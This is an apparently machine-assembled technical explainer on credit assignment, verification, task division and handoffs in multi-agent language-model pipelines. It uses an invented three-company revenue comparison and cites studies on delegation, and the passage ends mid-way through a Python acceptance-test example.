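# Credit assignment and verification in LLM agent pipelines that delegate subtasks

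## Delegated pipelines and the problem of telling which part failed

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network trained to produce text, pursues a goal by repeatedly using software tools, with the result of each action guiding its choice of the next. Many AI systems now combine several agents. One agent splits a task into subtasks, gives these to other agents or to ordinary software, and assembles the results into an answer. Splitting the work creates two problems. Something has to check each partial result before the rest of the system builds on it. And once people know the outcome, they need to find out which part of the system deserves the credit or the blame, a task computer scientists have called credit assignment since the early 1960s.

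### How a delegated task runs

A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and the surrounding software carries out, such as a web search, a database query or a few lines of code. The result comes back to the model as text. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, formalizes this cycle. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *x*ₜ, retrieves relevant context from its memory *m*ₜ, reasons, plans and takes an action *u*ₜ. A tool returns a result *o*ₜ. The agent then updates its memory to *m*ₜ₊₁ = ψ(*m*ₜ, *h*ₜ), where *h*ₜ = (*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *o*ₜ) is the record of the step and ψ is the system's rule for storing it. Through this update, whatever a tool returns at one step, including any errors, can be used in every later step.

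Delegation joins several of these loops. The orchestrator is the agent that divides the task, delegates the subtasks and combines the results. A sub-agent is a language model with its own context and tools that receives one subtask and returns a result. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering post from June 2025, describes a working example. When a user submits a query, the orchestrator plans a strategy, saves it to memory and creates sub-agents, each with a specific research task. They search in parallel and return their findings. The orchestrator combines these and decides whether to request more research. When it has enough, a separate agent matches the claims in the draft answer to their sources before the user receives it. A handoff is any transfer of instructions or results from one component to another.

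The system can record all of this in a trace, the sequence of messages, tool calls and observations in one run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists four kinds of information at each step: the agent's internal reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and what the environment returned. When several agents run at once, the trace branches, so *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) treats it as a graph of events, with links that show which event depended on which.

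These records can get very long. Zhang cites two models from the Chinese company Moonshot, Kimi K2.5 and its successor K2.6. By Moonshot's own figures, K2.5 ran up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps, and K2.6 ran up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

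### A wrong figure and a correct calculation

A much smaller example shows the difficulty. Suppose a user asks a system to compare the 2025 revenue growth of three companies, in euros. The companies and their figures are invented. Their fiscal years end at different times, so a fair comparison needs calendar-year revenue. The orchestrator assigns a sub-agent to each company to retrieve its revenue for 2024 and 2025. A currency tool converts dollars to euros at each year's average rate, here €0.92 per dollar for 2024 and €0.88 for 2025. Another sub-agent computes the growth rates, and a last one writes the answer.

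| Company | 2024 revenue | 2025 revenue | In millions of euros | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | €400m | €432m | 400 → 432 | 8.0% |
| Birch | $500m | $550m | 460 → 484 | 5.2% |
| Cedar, correct | $600m | $690m | 552 → 607.2 | 10.0% |
| Cedar, as retrieved | $600m | $644m | 552 → 566.7 | 2.7% |

Cedar's financial year ends on 30 June. The retriever for Cedar finds calendar-year revenue for 2024, but for 2025 it returns revenue for fiscal 2025, which ran from July 2024 to June 2025. That figure, $644m, comes from a real filing. The tool converts it correctly, the growth agent divides correctly, and the writer reports the result accurately. The answer ranks Cedar last, although Cedar grew fastest.

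Tests of real agents turn up mistakes like this. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark based on US company filings, has a separate error type, "time mismatch", for the wrong fiscal year or quarter. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) tested agents with access to a financial database on 500 questions, each with a single number as its answer. The best configuration, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, got 46 wrong, 29 of them because of confusion over the period.

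How often this happens depends a good deal on the task and the tools, though. In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 190 failed runs on another set of financial questions by the earliest cause of the wrong answer. The model attributed only three (1.6%) to period errors and 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence. No person validated its labels, so the exact shares deserve some caution. One case in the collection closely resembles the Cedar case. To decide whether Walmart or Tesla had the lower concentration ratio, an agent compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024.

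### Why the answer does not settle the cause

Someone who has the right figure for Cedar can tell that the answer is wrong, but cannot tell from the answer alone whether the retriever took the wrong period, the tool applied the wrong rate, the growth agent divided the wrong numbers or the writer mixed up two rows. Anthropic ran into this problem when users complained that its agents were "not finding obvious information". Bad search queries, poor sources and failing tools would all have led to that complaint, and the engineers could not tell which was the cause until they added full tracing.

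Failures are hard to trace partly because they appear late. Conventional software often halts with an error message near the fault, but the Cedar run never halts. Huo and colleagues describe runs of 50 to 200 steps in which a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many other decisions have built on it. In the Cedar run, an investigator working back from the symptom checks the writer first and then the growth agent, both of which worked properly.

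Errors can also cancel. Cedar's revenue for fiscal 2024 was $560m. If the retriever had taken the fiscal figure for both years, the growth agent would have compared $560m with $644m. That ratio is 1.15, the same as the ratio of $690m to $600m, so Cedar's growth would still have come out at the correct 10.0%. Anyone who scores only final answers would count the run as a success, and training on that score would reinforce fetching fiscal figures. If a developer then fixed only one of the two lookups, the final answer would become wrong.

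Now suppose that the original mistake coincides with a fault in the currency tool, which applies an old rate of €0.82 to Cedar's 2025 revenue. Cedar's growth comes out at −4.3%. Correcting only the period would raise it to 2.5%, and correcting only the rate would raise it to 2.7%, but Cedar would still be last. Either error alone is enough to make the run fail, so neither passes the natural test for a cause, which is that the run would have succeeded without it. The run therefore has no decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success.

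A bad instruction can look like bad execution. If the orchestrator asked for "Cedar's 2025 revenue" and left out the word "calendar", a retriever that returned the fiscal-year figure acted reasonably. Its output is identical to that of a retriever that failed to follow a precise instruction, but the orchestrator's instruction needs fixing, not the retriever. Anthropic's early orchestrator gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent explored the 2021 automotive chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

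The fault can also lie outside both agents. Kim and Huang traced the period errors in their study to conventions that the database's documentation did not explain. The database labels some fiscal years by the calendar year in which they begin, so the year from April 2022 to March 2023 appears as "2022FY". Asked about the fiscal year ending in March 2023, the agent understood the question but queried "2023FY" and got a figure for the wrong year. From the agent's messages alone, the error looks like carelessness about dates.

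Randomness also makes failures harder to trace. Language models sample their output, so the same request may produce the calendar figure in one run and the fiscal figure in the next. Huo and colleagues note that developers may then be unable to tell whether a failure came from a real defect, random sampling or a condition in the environment.

### The credit assignment problem

*Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) gave the classic statement of the problem. A game of chess or checkers ends in a win or a loss after a vast number of internal decisions, and a learning machine must divide the credit among them. Minsky considered dividing it equally, so that each of a million decisions would get a millionth. He thought this could work only where the decisions were largely independent, and that machines that divided credit this way were correspondingly weak at solving problems.

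Minsky's cautionary example was Friedberg's learning system, which generated random programs of 64 instructions for a very simple simulated computer. Whenever a program succeeded, the system strengthened the individual instructions in it. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky thought the credit for a working program belonged to groups of instructions that perform a function together, so rewarding single instructions was unlikely to work well.

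Later research concentrated on which moment in a sequence of actions earned the reward. Richard Sutton made this problem, called temporal credit assignment, the subject of his 1984 doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) illustrates it with chess again. The player receives +1, −1 or 0 only when the game ends, but the last move is not the whole reason for a win. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes this problem from structural credit assignment, which concerns the individual parameters in a neural network.

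With language-model agents, credit often has to be assigned across many turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey that followed Zhang's work on orchestration traces, puts typical runs at between 10 and more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering setup it cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If training spreads the final score evenly across a failed run, it penalizes an early bad tool call no more than each of the many sound actions that followed. In the Cedar run, this would penalize the growth agent's correct division as much as the retriever's mistake.

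When several agents are involved, credit assignment also has to identify which one was responsible, and their contributions can be very unequal. In the survey of orchestration traces, Zhang notes that one message from a critic agent, warning that a plan will not work, can turn a 1,500-step run from failure to success. Dividing credit equally would give that message no more weight than a routine one.

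Delegation also raises the question of whether the orchestrator should have created a particular sub-agent and given it that piece of the task. Minsky's later thinking offers a precedent. According to *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026), he came to hold that credit belongs less to the final act, or even to the winning strategy, than to the earlier choices that selected the strategy. In the example, the orchestrator gave each company to a separate retriever, so no retriever saw all three reporting periods. A single agent fetching all the figures might have caught the mismatch, or it might have made the same mistake three times.

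Such a question often cannot be answered from past runs. A successful run with a sub-agent does not show whether the orchestrator would have managed without one, and comparing average results with and without delegation mixes up different situations. Zhang's survey of credit assignment gives an extreme example, in which an agent takes a certain action exactly when some hidden condition holds, which is half the time, and succeeds in every run. The action might be essential when the condition holds and harmless otherwise, or it might make no difference when the condition holds and ruin the run otherwise. The records would be the same in either case. But in the first case, the agent would succeed in every run if it always took the action and in half of them if it never did, while in the second case these rates would be reversed. More data of the same kind would not help, so someone has to try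 the alternative or bring in assumptions from elsewhere.

### Checking before use and explaining afterwards

Verification happens before anything else uses an output, when nobody yet knows how the run will end. A verifier, which may be a program, a model or a person, compares the output with an acceptance test, a stated condition such as "the figure covers January to December 2025". Failure attribution starts once a run is known to have ended badly, and works back to the agent and step responsible. Credit assignment for training also works back from the outcome, but it covers successes as well as failures, and it gives each action a number that a training procedure uses to make the action more or less likely in future. An engineer about to rewrite the Cedar retriever's instructions needs the right diagnosis of this particular run. Training can still work when the credit is wrong in individual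 runs, provided that the errors roughly average out over many of them.

Verification helps with both, mainly by bringing the signal closer to the mistake. *Managing the Stochastic* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that invents a variable at step 2 but doesn't hit the resulting compilation error until step 50. With a check after every action, the system would not have to search 48 steps for the cause. Minsky quoted similar advice from the computer scientist Allen Newell, who wanted to break a game into goals and subgoals so that each play would yield far more information than "win, lose or draw". Checking the reporting periods right after retrieval would have stopped the Cedar run where it went wrong.

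Checks can provide useful evidence even when they do not stop a run. Huo and colleagues describe AgentRx, a diagnostic system in which a language model writes constraints that a correct run should satisfy. The system tests each step against these constraints and passes the resulting log to a judge, which has much less raw trace to interpret as a result.

However, passing a check rules out only the faults that the check tests for. Guan and colleagues observe that re-running an agent's calculation can reproduce the number without showing that the inputs suited the question. Only two of the 190 failures in their study were errors of arithmetic, sign or accounting identity. If the Cedar pipeline had recomputed the growth rate and logged a pass, an investigator might have assumed from the log that the revenue figures were right too, and looked for the fault elsewhere.

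Attribution shows which tests are worth writing. Guan and colleagues studied failed runs first, then designed their verifier with separate checks for the problems they found, covering periods, sources, comparability, arithmetic and formulas. A diagnosis of the Cedar run would suggest testing the start and end dates of every figure. If the orchestrator's instruction to the retriever didn't specify a period, the instruction would also need fixing, because the test needs a specified period to compare those dates with.

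## Dividing the task, tracking dependencies and handing over subtasks

An orchestrator has to decide whether it needs a sub-agent before instructing one. Sub-agents can work at the same time, and each can read long documents without filling up the orchestrator's context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. The drawback is that the orchestrator and its sub-agents share only the information they send each other.

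### When delegation helps

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, tested this trade-off on questions that seem ideal for delegation. Each prompt asked for several unrelated facts: the publication years of five books, the ages at which people won Nobel Prizes, the GDP growth of four countries, or the launch years of four products. The team split each of these datasets by knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. Four models from 2025 answered in four setups, with these average accuracies:

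| Setup | How it worked | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | The model answered from memory | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | The model searched the web itself | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | An orchestrator without web access answered from memory or sent the question to a sub-agent | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | The orchestrator had to send every question to a sub-agent | 0.77 | 0.66 |

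Testing four models on four datasets over two periods gives 32 comparisons between each form of delegation and the single agent. Optional delegation scored lower in 22 and higher in 7. Forced delegation scored lower in 21 and higher in 10. Some of these differences mean little, since one dataset had only 12 prompts after the cutoff and another had 20, but the largest are hard to dismiss. On GDP growth in 2025, GPT-5 scored 0.89 alone, 0.43 with optional delegation and 0.35 with forced delegation. The delegating systems did not run short of searches, because the rules allowed them up to twice as many in total as the single agent.

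Part of the problem was that orchestrators often added details to their instructions that the user had not given, such as a book's author or the kind of work a title referred to. When GPT-5 was forced to delegate and specified the kind of work, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% of the time for books from 2026. Asked about the 2026 book *The Night We Met*, it told a sub-agent to find the release year of a song by that name. The sub-agent answered 2015, which was correct for the song. Single agents also guessed wrongly, but less often, and they could see their own guess next to the search results.

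Information also got lost when sub-agents reported back to the orchestrator. Many web pages failed to open. When that happened, single agents still got 73% of the answers right, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. A single agent sees which site failed and can try another, but an orchestrator that isn't told about the failure may send a new sub-agent to the same blocked page. Sometimes the orchestrator received a correct answer and didn't use it. For example, one sub-agent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator chose 2022 instead. Such rejections were rare (under 1%), but orchestrators delegated between 6% and 9% of correctly answered questions a second time.

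The team's last explanation for the lost accuracy is wasteful tool use. About 11% of follow-up searches under delegation were just rewordings of the previous search, compared with 7% for single agents, and GPT-5 accounted for most of the difference. This difference seems too small to explain much of the loss.

Extra instructions helped little. Telling agents not to repeat searches barely changed how often they did so. Telling sub-agents to report pages they could not open raised GPT-5's accuracy on recent GDP figures to 0.51 when delegation was optional and 0.44 when it was forced, still about half of what it scored alone. The same instruction lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy by 8 or 9 points.

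Anthropic's research system is the best-known case on the other side. In the company's internal tests, an orchestrator running Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. On one task, naming every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the single agent searched for them one after another and failed. But Anthropic attributes much of the gain to using more tokens. Its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and its single agents about 4 times as many. In its analysis of a web-browsing benchmark, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens.

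Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on the same budget, using nine models and six benchmarks for a total of 260 configurations. On a financial analysis benchmark, a team with an orchestrator raised the success rate from 0.349 to 0.631, a relative gain of 80.8%. The work divided naturally into regulatory news, company filings and operations. On PlanCraft, a planning benchmark set in the game Minecraft, the same kind of team cut success from 0.568 to 0.282, and a team whose agents had no contact with each other cut it to 0.170. A single agent could craft a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the material and crafting. The team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, even though every agent could already see the inventory. Averaged over all benchmarks and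 team types, the effect of adding agents was −0.3%.

The most reliable predictor of a gain was the single agent's own success rate. Once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents seldom helped. This rule predicted the outcome correctly in 94% of 16 further model-benchmark pairings. The version that Kim and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, presents the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal law. The threshold fits the results of *Lost in Delegation* fairly well. Single agents there averaged about 0.76, which leaves little room for improvement. Forced delegation did help the small model Qwen3-30B, whose scores alone were low, raising them from 0.30 to 0.34 and from 0.39 to 0.44 on the two sets of GDP questions.

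Kim and colleagues also give figures for "error amplification": 17.2 for independent agents whose outputs the system simply joins, and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator that checks them. It would be easy to read these as failure rates. They are estimates, from the tokens in each trace, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. A simple bound shows that they could not be failure rates. If each of *n* agents makes an error with probability *p*, independently of the others, and any error spoils the result, the run fails with probability

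1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *np*.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses this bound to show that the team fails at most *n* times as often as one agent. The teams in the main experiment had no more than four agents. For three retrievers that are each wrong 10% of the time, the formula gives a failure rate of 27.1%. If the orchestrator catches half the errors, the rate falls to 14.3%.

Kim and colleagues found that failure rates differed much less than amplification factors. Independent agents failed 63% of tasks, single agents 53% and teams with an orchestrator 54%. In the regression, the amplification factor had no significant effect on success by itself (*p* = 0.658), although its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant. An orchestrator that checks outputs appears to undo the harm of splitting the work, which is a smaller benefit than the ratio of 17.2 to 4.4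 suggests.

### How current models decide

*MS-EVAL* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models delegate at the right moments. The team labeled 166 workplace tasks by hand, 89 as ones where sub-agents should help and 77 as ones a single agent can do efficiently. The rate of missed delegation is the share of the 89 tasks in which the orchestrator used no sub-agent, and the rate of needless delegation is the share of the 77 in which it used one. For the tasks each model chose to delegate, the table also gives ratios comparing it with the same model working alone. These ratios are derived from the study's normalized scores, and the cost ratio covers successful runs only.

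| Orchestrator | Missed delegation | Needless delegation | Success relative to working alone | Cost relative to working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 0.74 | 2.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 1.03 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 0.85 | 1.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| MiniMax M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 0.75 | 1.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol delegated almost everything, which hurt its performance. Kimi K3 missed half of the labeled opportunities to delegate, yet it gained more from delegation than any other model and was the only one to save money. MiniMax M3 delegated even less often and still lost accuracy, so delegating less does not alone explain Kimi K3's result.

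The labels mark places where delegation can save time, but they are not evidence that it makes success more likely. When Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the labeled plan for each task, it succeeded about as often as it did alone, with about 13% fewer sequential steps and at roughly three times the cost.

In 1,328 paired runs, delegation mode turned 130 failures into successes and 124 successes into failures. More than half of the new failures occurred because a sub-agent's failure carried through to the result. Delegation mode improved success, speed or cost in 625 runs, but in 305 of these the orchestrator did all the work itself.

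*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests orchestrators that cannot use tools or answer by themselves, and must create sub-agents and pick a model for each from a fixed pool. On 400 problems of eight types, the ten orchestrators averaged between 25 and 50 points out of 100, with GPT-5.4 scoring highest. Models from the pool averaged 18 to 24 points when they worked alone. Most of them were weaker than the orchestrators, so this is not evidence that a strong model should delegate work it could do itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 33 points as an orchestrator and 24 alone, but as an orchestrator it could also call on other models. A language model that graded how the orchestrators divided the task, delegated the parts and combined the results gave its lowest marks for combining the results.

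### Drawing the dependency graph

Once an orchestrator has decided to delegate, it needs to know which subtasks have to wait for others. A dependency graph records this. Its nodes are subtasks, its edges show which outputs each subtask needs, and it contains no cycles. For the comparison of Alder, Birch and Cedar, it has seven nodes:

| Subtask | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| R1: retrieve Alder's revenue | Company, years | Revenue in euros |
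| R2: retrieve Birch's revenue | Company, years | Revenue in dollars |
| R3: retrieve Cedar's revenue | Company, years | Revenue in dollars |
| C2: convert Birch's revenue | R2, exchange rates | Revenue in euros |
| C3: convert Cedar's revenue | R3, exchange rates | Revenue in euros |
| G: compute growth | R1, C2, C3 | Three growth rates |
| W: write the answer | G, user's question | Answer |

An ordinary program can then run the plan in topological order, in which every subtask comes after the ones it depends on. The program usually counts each subtask's unfinished inputs and starts every subtask whose count is zero, here the three retrievals. Each time a subtask finishes, the program lowers the count of those that depend on it and starts any that reach zero. If subtasks remain and none has a count of zero, the plan contains a cycle and somebody has to redraw it.

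The graph also shows how much time parallel work can save. A node *v* that takes time *d*(*v*) finishes at

*f*(*v*) = *d*(*v*) + max *f*(*u*),

where the maximum runs over the nodes *u* that feed into it. Suppose the retrievals take 40, 60 and 90 seconds, each conversion 1 second, the growth calculation 5 and the writing 10. One after another, the subtasks take 207 seconds. In parallel they take 106, the length of the path through Cedar, and a second agent for Alder would not shorten that.

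Gao and colleagues measured the same ratio of serial to actual time in SwarmBench. Kimi K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once but saved less time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Tasks also differ in how much of their work can run in parallel. In Ding and colleagues' plans, tasks that only gathered information used an average of 8.6 sub-agents in a single wave (a group that runs at the same time). Tasks that also produced documents needed about two waves, because the writing had to wait for the research.

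Every input and output needs a name and a type. If R3 returns only "644", the output doesn't show which period the number covers. If the type requires an amount, a currency, a unit, a start date, an end date and a source, the program can reject a figure for 2025 whose end date is 30 June. A retriever might still attach the wrong dates to a figure, so the content needs testing as well. A planner can write those tests while it builds the graph, as the VeriMAP system does.

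Each time a subtask runs, the program should also store the output under a new version number, along with the versions of the inputs, the instruction and the model that produced it. For example, version 1 of Cedar's revenue is $600m for 2024 and $644m for 2025. When someone corrects the 2025 figure to $690m, the program saves version 2, follows the edges from R3, marks C3, G and W as out of date, and runs them again. The outputs of R1, R2 and C2 stay the same.

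Spreadsheets recalculate the same way. The method saves money, and it also makes changes easier to trace, because a language model may give a different output each time it runs. If all seven subtasks ran again, Birch's figures might change too, and nobody could tell how much of the new ranking came from the correction to Cedar.

Sometimes the program can stop rerunning steps early. Suppose the retriever had used fiscal years for both of Cedar's figures, so that the errors canceled, and someone then replaced them with the calendar-year figures. The conversion and the growth calculation would run again, but Cedar's growth would still be 10.0%. Since the writer's input would not have changed, the program could keep the old answer.

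The program can also use the records to avoid mixing versions. Suppose the writer quotes both revenue and growth, so it takes input from C3 and G. If the correction arrives while the growth agent is still using the old figure, the answer could state that Cedar's revenue rose from €552m to €607.2m, an increase of 2.7%. The program should therefore confirm that all the writer's inputs derive from the same version of R3 before it starts the writer. Subtasks that change something outside the system, such as sending an email or placing an order, need separate treatment because running them again would repeat the action.

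### Fixed and revised plans

All of this is easiest when the orchestrator draws the whole graph first and keeps to it. People can inspect the plan in advance and compare one run with the next. Anthropic's engineers point out that this is rarely possible in research, because what an agent finds determines what it should look for next. Cedar's retriever might discover that the company publishes only fiscal-year and half-year figures. The orchestrator would then have to replace R3's lookup for 2025 with two lookups, one for January to June and one for July to December, and add a step that sums them.

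Ding and colleagues compared the two approaches using DeepSeek V4 Flash with the same three kinds of sub-agent. When the orchestrator had to get a full plan before it started, it delegated needlessly in 61.0% of the tasks that one agent could handle. When it decided as it went along, it did so in only 9.0%, but it missed 52.8% of the opportunities to delegate, compared with 15.7% with a full plan. In the tasks where the orchestrator delegated, neither approach beat a single agent on success, speed or cost. The choice of sub-agents mattered about as much as when the orchestrator planned. When it decided as it went along but could call on specialists, such as a financial analyst or a literature researcher, it delegated needlessly in 57.1% of the tasks that one agent could handle.

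A reasonable compromise is to fix the graph within each wave and revise it between waves. Anthropic's system, as the company described it in 2025, worked roughly this way. The orchestrator waited for each group of sub-agents to finish before continuing. This kept coordination simple, but the orchestrator could not redirect a sub-agent mid-search, and one slow search delayed everything else. Each revision should be recorded as a new version of the graph, with an edge from the finding that prompted it, so that anyone who later investigates the trace can see why its subtasks were there.

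### Dependencies that the graph misses

A graph helps only with the dependencies recorded in it. If two sub-agents write to the same file, such as a spreadsheet, the later one may overwrite the earlier one's work, even though the graph shows them as independent. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists similar problems from deployments with shared databases, including conflicting writes and agents that read out-of-date entries. Software development suffers from such problems more than most work because code in one file so often relies on code in another. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says that two of the best agents lose nearly half their capability when they share a task, and blames poor coordination more than poor coding.

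The system can log every file, table and web page that a sub-agent reads or writes and compare the log with the declared inputs and outputs. It can also give each sub-agent a separate workspace that contains only its declared inputs, so an undeclared dependency usually shows up at once as a missing file.

Unstated assumptions leave no such record. In the table of seven subtasks, all three retrievers depend on what "2025" means, but the graph has no node for it. Each retriever can interpret it differently without reading or writing anything unusual. The remedy is to make the reporting period, "1 January to 31 December", a separate input and connect it to R1, R2 and R3. If the user later asks for fiscal years instead, the graph will show that all three have to run again. However, somebody has to notice the assumption first, and some conflicts between subtasks become visible only when the orchestrator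 joins the results.

Source data can also change during a run. Birch might restate its 2024 revenue an hour after the retriever read it. The system's records would still show every version as up to date, because no subtask has run again. The system can catch some of these cases by storing a retrieval time with each output and limiting how long the output stays valid. The limit could be days for annual accounts, but might have to be seconds for a share price.

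### What a handoff must contain

Many failures in multi-agent systems begin with what agents tell each other or leave out. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven open-source frameworks in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and found failure rates from 41% to 86.7%. They and six expert annotators used execution traces to build MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The collection later grew to 1,642 traces. In an early version, problems of specification and system design made up 41.77% of failures, misalignment between agents 36.94%, and poor verification 21.30%.

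Better instructions would not prevent every failure in the first two groups, because some of those failures are agents ignoring a clear instruction or repeating a step. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributes 11.8% of failures to disobeying the task's instructions, 7.4% to drifting off the task, 6.8% to not asking about something unclear, and 0.8% to withholding information. It presents these as results from its own runs, but its figures for disobeying instructions and for stepping outside a role are identical to MAST's, so the breakdown may not be independent evidence.

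The agents that Cemri and colleagues studied mostly shared a workspace, which also limits how far their percentages for each type of failure apply to sub-agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that three of MAST's categories (repeated steps, lost conversation history and restarted conversations) do not arise when every agent has its own context. Sub-agents usually have their own context, and the handoff is often their only source of information about the task.

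A complete handoff to Cedar's retriever might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find Cedar's revenue for 1 January to 31 December in 2024 and in 2025, so that we can compare its growth with that of two other companies |
| Inputs | The user's question, word for word; Cedar's financial year ends on 30 June |
| Limits | Use company filings; make at most ten searches; do not convert currencies |
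| Output format | For each year: amount, currency, unit, start date, end date and source |
| Failures and uncertainty | Report any page that did not open; mark estimates; if no source covers the exact period, return what you found and explain the gap |

The first four parts largely match what Anthropic's engineers settled on after their early orchestrator wrote instructions that were too short. Each sub-agent's instructions now state its objective, its output format, which tools and sources to use, and where its task ends. The engineers also limited effort, because early versions started as many as 50 sub-agents for simple questions. The orchestrator's guidance is now to use one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, and two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison.

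The inputs should include the user's own words. In cases like *The Night We Met*, a sub-agent that could read the original question would have seen that it concerned a book. Details added by the orchestrator can also be useful. In *Lost in Delegation*, naming the right author helped a sub-agent find an obscure novel. It would make sense to include such details but label them as guesses, although Stojanovska and colleagues did not test this.

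Leaving the output format vague is risky with weaker models. *MASLab* (2025) examined failures of the AgentVerse framework running on a small model, Qwen2.5-14B. On two of three benchmarks, more than half of the failures were outputs in the wrong format, which left the system without a final answer. Stronger models probably make this mistake less often, but the format still matters when a program has to read the output, for example when it expects a date and gets a paragraph.

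An agent that receives only a number cannot tell whether it is a guess or a well-sourced figure, so uncertainty is easily lost between agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline in which an early stage passed on thin evidence. The later stages did not check whether the evidence was meaningful, and the pipeline produced a confident probability.

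Asking sub-agents to report failed pages has had mixed results, which suggests that the orchestrator also needs instructions for handling those reports. If Cedar's retriever reports that it found only fiscal-year figures, the orchestrator can look for half-year reports, ask the user whether fiscal years will do, or leave Cedar out of the ranking and explain why. Without instructions, it may send another sub-agent to the same filing.

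## Writing acceptance tests for each subtask

The handoff to Cedar's retriever described the result the orchestrator wanted, but something still has to check what comes back before the currency tool uses it. The orchestrator can write that test itself because it has the user's question and the whole plan. It can also write the test early enough to notice when no good test exists. In their benchmark, Ding and colleagues told orchestrators to delegate only work that leads to "an independently verifiable deliverable".

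### From format checks to proofs

The fastest test is a format check. In milliseconds, a program confirms that every required field is there and has the right type, for example that an amount is a number. This keeps later programs from crashing, but it doesn't catch wrong values of the right type. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), even models that followed the required structure more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of the individual values wrong.

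Range and consistency checks compare values with fixed limits or with one another. For example, revenue should be positive, and regional sales should add up to the total. These checks catch large errors, such as thousands mistaken for millions, but miss errors that produce plausible values.

An executable test runs something and compares the result with a known answer. To test a currency converter, a program can enter $100m at a rate of 0.92 and check that the result is €92m. Somebody must know the right answer in advance, and the test covers only the cases it tries.

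When nobody knows the answer, the verifier can compute it a different way and check whether the results match. For example, it can substitute a solution back into the original equation, or add up four quarterly figures to test an annual one.

Checking a claim against its cited source takes more work, because the verifier must open and interpret the document. FinVerify, the system from Guan and colleagues, divides this work between a language model and ordinary code. The model extracts each figure along with its period, unit, company and a word-for-word quotation from the evidence. The code discards any quotation that does not appear in the evidence or does not contain the number, then applies fixed rules to accept the answer, reject it, or abstain if evidence is missing.

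On the set of questions that supplied the 190 failures, 76.7% of the answers FinVerify accepted were correct, compared with 56.4% for a language model acting as judge. FinVerify abstained on about a fifth of the answers. When it could use the structured data that companies file with US regulators, 99.8% of the answers it accepted were correct, but it did little better than the judge when it had only a passage and a table. Its weak point is that a model still labels the period of each figure, and Guan and colleagues did not measure how often the label is wrong.

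A formal proof covers every case at once. *Soteria* (2026) translates an agent's plan into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and rejects the plan if any path through it can break a rule. One rule requires that before an agent cancels a reservation, it must have confirmed that the customer has not yet flown on it. A similar rule for the revenue comparison would be

∀*c*₁ ∈ Convert ∃*c*₂ ∈ PeriodCheck: *c*₂ ≺ *c*₁ ∧ *c*₂.figure = *c*₁.figure ∧ *c*₂.result = true,

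where ≺ means "comes before". In words, the system may convert a figure only after that figure has passed a period check. The proof guarantees that the check ran and passed, but not that it read the filing correctly.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) therefore makes the agent attach a proof to each tool call, which a small trusted program checks before it lets the call run. A sample contract for a travel agent caps spending at 2,000 and requires hotels rated at least 7. Each rule has to be written in logic, which is much easier for a budget than for the quality of a summary.

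### Tests for the revenue comparison

For Cedar's 2025 figure, the first few tests could look like this in Python:

```
r = output["revenue_2025"]
assert r["amount"] > 0 and r["currency"] == "USD"
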